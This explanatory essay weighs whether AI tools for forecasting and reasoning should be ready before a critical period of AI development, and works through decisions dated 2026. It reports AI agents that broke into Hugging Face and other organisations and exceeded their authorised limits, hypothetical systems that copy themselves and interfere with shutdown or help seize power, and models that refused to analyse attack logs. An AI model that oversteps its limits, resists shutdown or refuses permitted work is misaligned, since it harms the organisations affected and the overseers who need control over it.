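# Should AI tools for better reasoning be ready before the most dangerous phase of AI development?

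## What is the timing argument for epistemic AI?

Epistemic AI refers to AI tools meant to help people form accurate beliefs and reason well, such as systems that forecast events, check facts, gather evidence on a question, or work through the possible consequences of a decision. Since January 2024, a small group of researchers has argued that these tools will matter most if they already work and people already trust them when companies and governments make their most important decisions about powerful AI. Those decisions may fall within a short period, so on this view the tools need to be ready before then. Critics reply that progress in AI will produce good reasoning tools anyway, so nobody needs to speed up their development.

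### Two examples of the tools

A forecasting system estimates the probability of an event, such as a parliament passing a bill by June. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle very rapid AI progress, Lukas Finnveden sketches how a strong future system might learn to do this. For events a day away, some AI models would write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others would forecast the answers, and others would read the paper and mark the forecasts, giving developers a very large supply of practice material. For events one to twelve months away, there is less material. Developers would tell different systems to reason in different ways, see which ways produce better forecasts, and teach the models those. Beyond about a year, developers would have no independent way to check answers, and would have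 to rely on human feedback and on habits of reasoning that had worked at shorter range. Many of the questions people would most like to ask about powerful AI reach more than a year ahead.

A scenario tool shows the ways a decision could turn out. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs Elicit, a company that makes a tool for finding and interpreting scientific literature, described an unfinished one in an October 2025 talk, later published as Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* In his example, a user wants to know what would happen if California tried to secede from the United States. The tool first prompts the user for the relevant sources (federal statutes, Supreme Court cases, government reports) and the aspects of the outcome they care about. It then draws up a table of outcomes: the courts block the attempt, the federal government suppresses it, or the two sides negotiate a constitutional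 exit. The table gives each outcome's estimated probability, political consequences and likely timeline, and clicking on any entry shows the quotation behind it. At most one of these outcomes will happen, so a scenario tool is harder to grade than a forecasting system.

### The vocabulary of timing

Automated AI research means that AI systems do most of the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. It matters because it could start a feedback loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI systems could find better algorithms, which yield better AI systems, which find better algorithms again, all without additional computer chips. The loop could also die out. If the first generation of automated researchers doubles the performance of its successors, but those successors achieve only a 1.5-fold gain, progress speeds up and then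 slows. For growth to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance, many times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, such as automated AI research. Takeoff speed is how fast capability grows after AI begins doing much of the AI research. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts many years. Timelines and takeoff speed can vary separately. Someone might expect automated research within two years followed by slow growth, or in twenty years followed by a very sudden rise.

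The critical period, or "crunch time", is when people make the most consequential and least reversible decisions about powerful AI. Even people who expect such a period disagree about how long it would last. Stuhlmüller suggests perhaps six to twelve months between when AI starts doing AI research and the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a few years with about a century's worth of technological progress. A tool that needs a year to win its users' trust could help during the longer period but come too late for the shorter one.

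### The five premises

Put in full, the argument has five premises.

1. A short period will hold decisions about AI with outsized and partly irreversible effects.
2. Better reasoning would improve those decisions.
3. By default the tools that could supply better reasoning will arrive too late, or people will trust them too late.
4. Work done now shortens the delay, and the gain lasts until the critical period.
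5. Waiting, and doing the same work later with stronger AI, would not be better.

If all five premises hold, some people should be building, testing and spreading epistemic AI now. If any one of them fails, so does the argument. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and thought them independent, should give the whole argument only about a one-in-three chance. The premises are correlated, since a very fast takeoff makes both a short critical period and a late arrival of the tools more likely, and this raises the figure somewhat. Even a one-in-three chance can justify a good deal of work when the stakes are high. But the premises concern different things, from the pace of research to the habits of institutions, so each needs to be tested against its own evidence.

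Under premise 1, MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind decisions such as how to keep control of advanced AI, what to do about new weapons, whether digital beings should have rights, and who may claim resources in space. They worry that people will not speed up along with technology. They ask the reader to imagine people living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

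Finnveden gives the boldest version of premise 2. In a 2024 Forethought essay, he argues that hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over, so a takeover would most likely happen through "unforced errors" by people who underestimated the risk. He thinks his own probability of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. This estimate is one person's judgement, with no data behind it, and it assumes that people with better beliefs would act on them.

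Premise 3 depends on the lag between when general AI capability would allow a tool and when the right people use it and rightly trust it. The fullest treatment is Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. It argues, without claiming that the lag is long, that a few months could be enough to change the order in which capabilities arrive, so that a tool for reducing a risk comes before the capability that creates the risk. It expects market forces to produce most valuable applications fairly soon, and estimates that the most profitable ones might be sped up by only weeks or months, but neglected ones perhaps by many months or even years. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the lag with mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which arrived only in late 2020 although the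 underlying technology had proved itself by the mid-2000s. But the vaccines took less than a year once the need was plain, so the example also suggests that the lag can be short.

To shorten the lag, Forethought proposes collecting specialised data, writing tests that measure how well a tool does its job, and building scaffolds, which are the prompts, software, data access and workflow around a model that make it do a task well. Other proposals include better interfaces, a trusted brand, and persuading those who control computing power to devote some of it to these tools. Premise 4 also requires the gain to last. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, accept that strong and long-lasting boosts will be hard to achieve, but argue that a boost that fades quickly may still be worth having if it comes at a crucial time.

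Premise 5 is separate from premise 3 because waiting could still be the better plan even if the tools would arrive late by default. A funder might save its money and spend all of it in the first weeks of automated research, when each dollar buys far more work. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting is often right. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for instance, paying people to search for drug candidates by hand today has limited value. But they think waiting is wrong when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it, when an opportunity closes early, or when the work takes time that AI cannot shorten, such as negotiating a treaty or training officials.

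For epistemic AI in particular, Finnveden's *Project ideas* adds that a reputation for accuracy takes years to build, and that people may find it easier to accept a method before they know which side of a controversy it will favour. Rival political parties might agree at first to give weight to an AI system's answers, but once it has contradicted one of them, that party has a reason to deny that the system is reliable.

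The five premises leave out the risks of building these tools. Work on reasoning tools might draw more money and talent into AI and so speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and 80,000 Hours warns that a system good at forecasting might also be a step towards one that is dangerously good at planning. It expects the effect on overall investment to be very small compared with the billions that companies already spend, and it advises people to choose lower-risk tools, such as fact-checkers. This reassurance is plausible for a fact-checker but less so for a strong general forecaster, which most of these authors want first.

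### Who put the argument forward, and how it changed

Finnveden gave an early version of the argument in January 2024, in a list of projects for people who expected AI to transform the world within about ten years. He considered the work urgent because good AI advice would help with many upcoming decisions, and because early habits and reputations might shape what people trust for a long time. He was as worried about AI that persuades people of falsehoods as he was hopeful about AI that informs them. By August 2024 he was more selective about projects, because he expected much of the work that improved AI reasoning in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years. He recommended projects that neither more computing power nor the AI industry would make pointless.

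In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse included reasoning tools in a broader plan of preparation, and wanted people to build and test them early enough for wide use by the time AI research takes off. Three days later, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discussed epistemic tools alongside two other kinds: tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as AI that does safety research. One reason they gave for preferring this work to trying to slow AI down is that anyone can start building a useful tool, whereas delaying a dangerous one may take widespread agreement.

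In September 2025, Zershaaneh Qureshi based career advice for 80,000 Hours on the argument, though she was more cautious than her sources. Stuhlmüller gave his talk a month later. His company sells a tool of the kind he recommends, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but he also invited his audience to ask whether it would "all just happen automatically as a result of AI progress". In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden revised the argument in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* to allow for AI systems that do the development work themselves, in which case building the tools may no longer be the hard part.

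These statements come from a small, closely connected group of people, so their agreement is weak evidence that the argument is right. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thank Finnveden, MacAskill, Moorhouse and Stuhlmüller for comments or conversations, and Stuhlmüller thanks Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden. Qureshi acknowledges that the profile draws heavily on Forethought's work.

Forethought and 80,000 Hours disagree about how much effort the timing argument justifies. Forethought suggested in 2025 that "perhaps around 30%" of the people working on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future) should focus on AI tools straight away, and thought the share could easily rise above half later. 80,000 Hours wanted roughly a few hundred people, and only those with good judgement who like starting projects. The figures are not directly comparable, because Forethought's covers all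 three groups of tools, including automated safety research, which might absorb a great many people, while the 80,000 Hours figure covers only epistemic and coordination tools. Neither organisation offers a calculation. Part of the gap comes from their attitudes to a young field. Forethought sees its neglect as a reason to work on it, while 80,000 Hours stresses that nobody yet knows which work will prove useful and that some of it may do harm. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that Forethought is more optimistic and that its own profile may underrate the area.

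### The redundancy objection

The redundancy objection is that general AI progress will supply good reasoning tools by default, so preparing them early gains little. Among the proponents of early preparation, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list several parts of this objection, and 80,000 Hours concedes that it is right to some extent. The largest AI companies are spending billions on models that reason well about everything, and such models need little extra help to forecast, check facts or lay out scenarios. Hand-built additions to today's models soon become obsolete, as older translation software did after deep learning arrived. Where a specialised product is still worth having, somebody will pay for it. Traders want forecasts, and businesses want systems that are correct more than they want pleasant ones, as one reader argued in a LessWrong reply to *AI for AI for Epistemics*. The same reader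 pointed out that good research largely consists of judging what people already know and what they can infer from it. If so, an AI system able to take over AI research must already reason well, and AI could not become dangerously capable long before it had sound judgement. The most awkward point for the timing argument is that its proponents expect the critical period to begin when AI labour becomes abundant, which would also make missing tools easy to build. The leaders of AI companies, whose decisions may matter most, would have the strongest models first. People could therefore get these tools with little effort when they most needed them, and those who had spent years on early versions could have used that time on problems that AI was not about to solve.

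## Which decisions would the tools have to inform, and how fast do they come?

The redundancy objection is strongest where a decision-maker has time to adopt a new tool after a hard choice comes up. A company that finds one of its AI systems misbehaving may have hours, while two governments negotiating a treaty may have years. The most direct test of premise 1, that a short period will include unusually important and partly irreversible decisions about AI, is to look at the decisions.

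*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, has the widest catalogue. It lists "grand challenges", developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. The paper sorts these challenges by subject, but sorting them by who decides makes it easier to see what each person would need to know, how long they would have, and whether they could change their mind.

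### Decisions for companies

An AI company has to decide whether to start a training run and later whether to continue it. To decide, it needs to know what the finished model could do, whether the model will act as its developers intend (its alignment), and whether thieves could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The company can restart a stopped run, so stopping only causes a delay, but delays matter when competitors are close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a six-week pause uses up a good part of a lead. Theft of the weights is worse than a delay because the company can't take back a copied file.

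The next decision is whether to release a model. A company can withdraw a model that customers reach over the internet, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare withdrawal to a manufacturer recalling a faulty car, and doubt that it will always be possible. A more capable system with goals of its own might behave well until it had copied itself and interfered with the means of shutting it down. A release therefore becomes harder to reverse as models improve, and a company may not know when recall has stopped working. Keeping a model in-house does not remove the problem. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never released, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

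Companies also decide how much research to hand to AI systems. They need to know how good the AI's work is when nobody checks all of it, and how much more capable the next model will be. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait of its own. The wait gives human researchers time to study the new model, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026). For the timing argument, these figures show how long one of the main deciders thinks people need and how little time a company allows itself when no law applies.

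A company might still fail to recognize that something serious has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people will never agree that it has, and they suggest settling on a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

The decision to rely on an AI system's advice is even harder to date. People start by asking for summaries, later ask for recommendations, and eventually stop reading the underlying evidence. To do this safely, they need to know whether the adviser is honest and competent. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an adviser could be sycophantic, confirming what its user already believes, or could push the user to reconsider. Human evaluators can catch some bad behaviour now, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this check to weaken as systems become too capable for people to follow. A reasoning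 tool built on the same model would share many of its faults, so better AI advice cannot settle this decision alone. Each act of reliance is easy to reverse, but it is much harder to restore the habit of checking once staff have lost it.

### Decisions for governments

Governments would have to decide whether a company may train or release a particular model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a framework that includes compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators (outside reviewers with nearly the same access as employees). Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment when a model falls short of safety requirements. The regulator would need to know what the model can do and how good the company's safeguards are, and the company holds much of that information. The regulator could later lift a ban that proved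 mistaken. Passing the law is the slow part, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

Emergency powers are much quicker. Tom's Hardware reports that American export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic then restored the model with a single filter, which blocked one technique for finding software vulnerabilities. Officials using such powers need to know whether a danger is real and whether a measure narrower than a ban would address it. They can err by doing too little or too much, since a ban also cuts off customers who use the model for harmless work.

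Two further decisions concern other countries. A government must decide how far to help companies protect their model weights against foreign spies, which requires estimating what a rival could steal and how it would use it. Governments must also decide whether to make agreements with rivals, which requires knowing whether the other side will comply and what each side means by the terms. Treaties are slow to negotiate, but governments may need to use them quickly. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Officials in that position might have only hours to respond, and only the definitions and contacts left by earlier negotiators to work with.

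### Decisions for whole societies

Parliaments, courts, voters and customers would together make some of the largest decisions, such as whether AI systems have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. Nobody knows which features would make a non-biological system conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that commercial pressure will distort the evidence. Customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners will gain from systems that deny having any, so what a system says about its feelings will be unreliable.

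People might mistreat vast numbers of AI systems that can suffer, or give AI systems political rights in a form that hands them power. If every running copy of an AI system had a vote, for example, whichever systems copied themselves fastest would win elections. Society may have years to think about this, but any early rule will become harder to change as AI systems and the businesses that depend on them grow in number.

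Of the decisions MacAskill and Moorhouse list, who holds power seems the most likely to be irreversible. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can desert him. They argue that a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would remove this limit. They expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because AI systems could seize power more easily for willing humans than on their own. Anyone who gained control this way would also control any more capable AI developed later, so nobody else could use it to undo the result.

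MacAskill and Moorhouse think countries are likely to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. If settled star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them indefinitely. They suggest a temporary agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which would postpone the decision until better advice is available.

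### Which decisions can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply their test for when waiting is wrong to every challenge in the catalogue. Atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) and technology for reshaping human preferences will probably come late, so early work on them has limited value. Takeover risk, highly destructive weapons, concentration of power and damage to public reasoning may all arrive before the AI that could manage them. The best opportunities to act may close early for concentration of power, competition between states, the lock-in of particular values, the treatment of digital beings and the governance of space.

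Their example of a closing opportunity is a bargain between the United States and China. Today each might promise to share power and benefits if it reaches superintelligence first, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything. Once one country has superintelligence, it has no reason to make that promise. The argument assumes that both governments would prefer the guaranteed share, and that a promise made now would bind the winner later, which is doubtful.

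If they are right about the closing opportunities, premise 1 needs to allow for deadlines before the critical period. Decisions about treaties, norms and who holds office come earlier and take a long time. A tool for helping a government negotiate with a rival would have to be ready before a tool for helping a company judge a new model during a takeoff, even though the negotiators have far more time to decide.

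MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate fast decisions by imagining the events of the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. But the comparison assumes that leaders cannot slow events down, and the companies building AI sometimes can. Events in 2026 provide real durations to compare with these hypothetical ones.

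### The decisions of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the dates that followed. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI contacted it to ask about the attack. On 19 July OpenAI linked suspicious activity on its own systems to its security tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face for help in cancelling some stolen login details, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, about a day after it understood what had happened, but for the previous week it hadn't known that it had a decision to make.

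Some of the evidence was older. OpenAI concluded that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Counting from then, the company had months to act before the attack.

Hugging Face also had trouble with its tools. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's staff first tried to analyse the records of the attack with Fable 5 and an earlier Anthropic model, but both refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, and carried on. The episode supports both sides of the wider argument, because the best-known tools would not do an urgent job but the staff quickly found a substitute.

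Other companies then checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google reported its case only after the *Wall Street Journal* made enquiries, saying on 18 September that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May, about four months earlier.

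OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by practising tasks, for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

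Four more decisions came within ten days. After another of its agents exceeded its limits on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

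The fourth was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing is voluntary, and no court can enforce the accord.

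A slower decision came in the autumn. Anthropic wrote in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model. On 30 November Amodei announced that the start had moved from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it could slip further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also put off the general release of some advanced models.

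The table compares these decisions. For each one, the last column applies the kinds of tool that Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes: forecasting, scenario planning, and automated analysis of public and private records.

| Date (2026) | Decider and decision | Days available | Unknown at the time | What a reasoning tool might have supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | US government: export controls that took Fable 5 offline | Not public; the block lasted 18 days | Whether a narrow filter would be enough | Scenarios comparing a full block with narrower limits |
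| 16–21 July | OpenAI: contain its agents, tell Hugging Face and the public | About 1 after finding the cause, following a week of not knowing | Whose agents had carried out the attack | A match between OpenAI's own records and Hugging Face's disclosure |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI: two-week pause in part of its training | Up to 29 after the attribution | Whether newer models would behave the same way | Forecasts of a repeat, with and without new controls |
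| 31 August (announced) | Anthropic: halt external cybersecurity evaluations | Up to 32 after it disclosed its own incidents | Whether other tests had similar faults | A search of past test records for similar cases |
| 20 September | OpenAI: pause training of its most capable models | About 1 | What other weaknesses remained | Little on the first day; estimates of remaining risk before restarting |
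| 25 September | US and China: incident channel and dialogue | No fixed deadline; 54 days until the leaders met again | What counts as an incident, and who answers | Imagined incidents, to test the definitions |
| 28 September | OpenAI: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Days or weeks before the planned October release | How often the model would exceed its authority in ordinary use | Short-range forecasts that developers could check against tests |
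| 29 September | White House and six companies: voluntary accord | No fixed deadline | Whether the signatories would comply | Public tracking of each commitment |
| 26 October (first disclosed) | Anthropic: delay pretraining until January | Months, to a deadline it set itself | Whether six weeks would be long enough | Forecasts of when the security work would finish |

Several entries in the last column would have been hard to supply in 2026. Forethought warns that the information analysts most need is often hidden, and here much of it was in one company's private records. It also warns that forecasting systems do worst where past cases give the least guidance, which was true of most of these incidents. Scenarios are even harder to check than forecasts. The two most plausible entries are the match between records in July and the short-range forecasts about GPT-6.1 Astra, because developers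 could have checked the answers within days. Better information might still not have changed anyone's choice.

### Days, months and reversals

Incidents forced the quickest decisions. In July and again in September, OpenAI had about a day to act after understanding a problem. Its August pause came up to four weeks after the attribution, and the release decision was tied to a launch date. Decisions involving governments took longer, except for the June export controls, and have produced less. Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in November, and afterwards US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Shortly before the meeting, an investor quoted by the Straits Times was still asking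 what would count as an incident for the hotline and who would staff each end.

The decisions also came close together. Between 20 and 29 September, OpenAI had to handle a pause and a cancelled release while its leaders prepared for a White House meeting, and two governments announced a new channel for this kind of incident. This is the best support the year offers for premise 1, since the same few people had to deal with several large questions at once. It was still milder than what MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. By Amodei's account, AI cannot yet build its successor, so the feedback loop that is supposed to push such decisions closer together had not fully started.

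Most of the decisions did not last. Fable 5 came back after 18 days. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and its September pause 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Anthropic's delay runs until at least January.

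These reversals count against the claim that the decisions were irreversible, but less than they seem to, because a company that pauses can always start again, whereas the harm from carrying on may be permanent. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company cannot undo whatever those agents saw or changed. The decisions to resume therefore had more at stake. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after fixing flaws that its own tests had found. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year, said they had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found. Nobody outside the company could say whether 11 days had been long enough.

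It is also unclear how short the deadlines were, because the companies set many of them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that outsiders cannot check the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. The post also notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. A company that can delay a release for four months does not have to decide in 20 minutes. But the same post quotes Amodei as saying that the Mythos delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company can therefore delay while it has a lead, but each week of delay would matter more in a faster takeoff.

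Continuing AI development without a pause may be the least reversible choice of the year, though nobody announced it as a decision. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development both infeasible and undesirable, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement, then resume slowly if China was set on racing regardless. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by the Straits Times, thinks any kind of arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

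If Lifland is right, the six-week delays matter much less than the months in which two governments decide whether to begin serious talks. The most important decision of the period would then be a slow one, and a tool could still help if it arrived partway through. For the fast decisions, the tool would have to be inside the company beforehand, with access to its records. In July, it took most of the week to find out whose agents they were.

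## Do critical decisions go wrong for want of knowledge?

The one fact OpenAI lacked about the July attack was that the agents were its own, and it acted within a day of finding out. Premise 2, that better reasoning would improve the critical decisions, assumes that many of the decisions ahead will also go wrong because people lack knowledge. The rival view is that the people in charge will understand the danger well enough but carry on because competitors, investors or voters give them reason to. In that case, a better forecast would change very little.

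### What Finnveden's estimate means

Finnveden is the main advocate of the first view. In his essay for Forethought he applies the idea of unforced errors to human extinction as well as to AI takeover. Hardly anyone powerful wants everybody dead, and he strongly suspects that the others could stop the few exceptions. On this view catastrophe usually requires somebody to misjudge the danger. Hence his estimate, a personal judgement and not a measurement, that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of an AI takeover. (Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.)

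Finnveden's estimate is for a world in which people in general see the risk clearly, a much bigger change than one company buying a good forecasting tool. Such a world would probably also have competent regulators and candid companies, which would lower the risk on their own. So better beliefs would cause only part of the estimated drop in risk.

How much risk correcting mistaken beliefs would remove depends on whether people act on what they believe. If mistaken beliefs account for 80% of the risk and people act on corrected beliefs 60% of the time, correcting the mistaken beliefs removes 48% of the risk. If people act on corrected beliefs only 20% of the time, it removes 16%. Finnveden and his critics could therefore agree on the 80% and still disagree about how much correcting beliefs would help.

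He thinks political and self-serving pressures already distort what people believe, and that these pressures won't disappear when AI improves. This makes the two views harder to separate, because someone with a strong reason to carry on also has a strong reason to think that carrying on is safe.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic provides the best-documented test. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards, and it would pause if it could not put them in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, note that the pledge always had an escape clause. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the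 same capability without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the pledge as binding.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped it. The new version separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which the danger to the public depends on all developers together, so if one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

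This looks like strong support for the rival view. Anthropic had warned about the risks for years, yet it weakened its promise because of what other companies might do. It did not argue that AI had turned out to be safer than it feared.

However, when Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it gave three reasons for the change, which were an unfavourable political climate, safeguards that no company could achieve alone, and a "zone of ambiguity" about how dangerous its models are. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Without clear evidence, it had a weak case for asking governments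 and competitors to act. Faster and clearer evidence could have helped, although the slow part was laboratory work, which a reasoning tool cannot do.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find out whether a model was over one of the higher thresholds. Williams and Freund explain that the company had an incentive not to declare this, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause. The same pressure would have affected the work of forecasters or AI tools inside the company, because someone has to choose the questions and decide what counts as crossing a threshold.

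Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it, because they think an honest statement of the constraints is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still think something was lost, since a pause is expensive and would have shown outsiders that the company took the risk seriously. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports instead, and they doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying the model's release would get the same reaction as a pause.

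### The calls to slow down

By the summer many people inside the companies were saying openly that they might need to slow down. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, each company and country keeps going because of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the letter careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the politics of regulation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly reports that the companies were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down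 alone.

These people are among the best informed in the world on this subject, and the obstacle they describe is competition. But new knowledge from the same summer also changed one leader's mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Two developments changed his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and Hugging Face was attacked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Finnveden's theory predicts this kind of change, but it took an actual attack to bring it about, and a forecast made in May might not have had the same effect.

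Amodei's next actions fit the rival view better. Anthropic took only the first of his three steps on its own, by agreeing to admit embedded evaluators. Limits on the pace of progress had to wait for other companies and governments. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends. Both numbers come from Amodei, who had the same information, so ignorance cannot explain the gap. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. In his defence, Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on the next one immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

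In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, and adds that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that regulation is the way to change what companies do, because it changes what is profitable.

Finnveden's strongest support in this dispute is a sentence in Amodei's second essay, where Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If he means it, one leading company's conduct depends on a single belief, and good evidence about that belief would be very valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is doubtful. He complains that Amodei asserts the belief without arguing for it, and says Amodei has to hold it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying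 near the front in order to pull others towards safer practices. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei would be most resistant to contrary evidence from a reasoning tool on this question, where it could do the most good.

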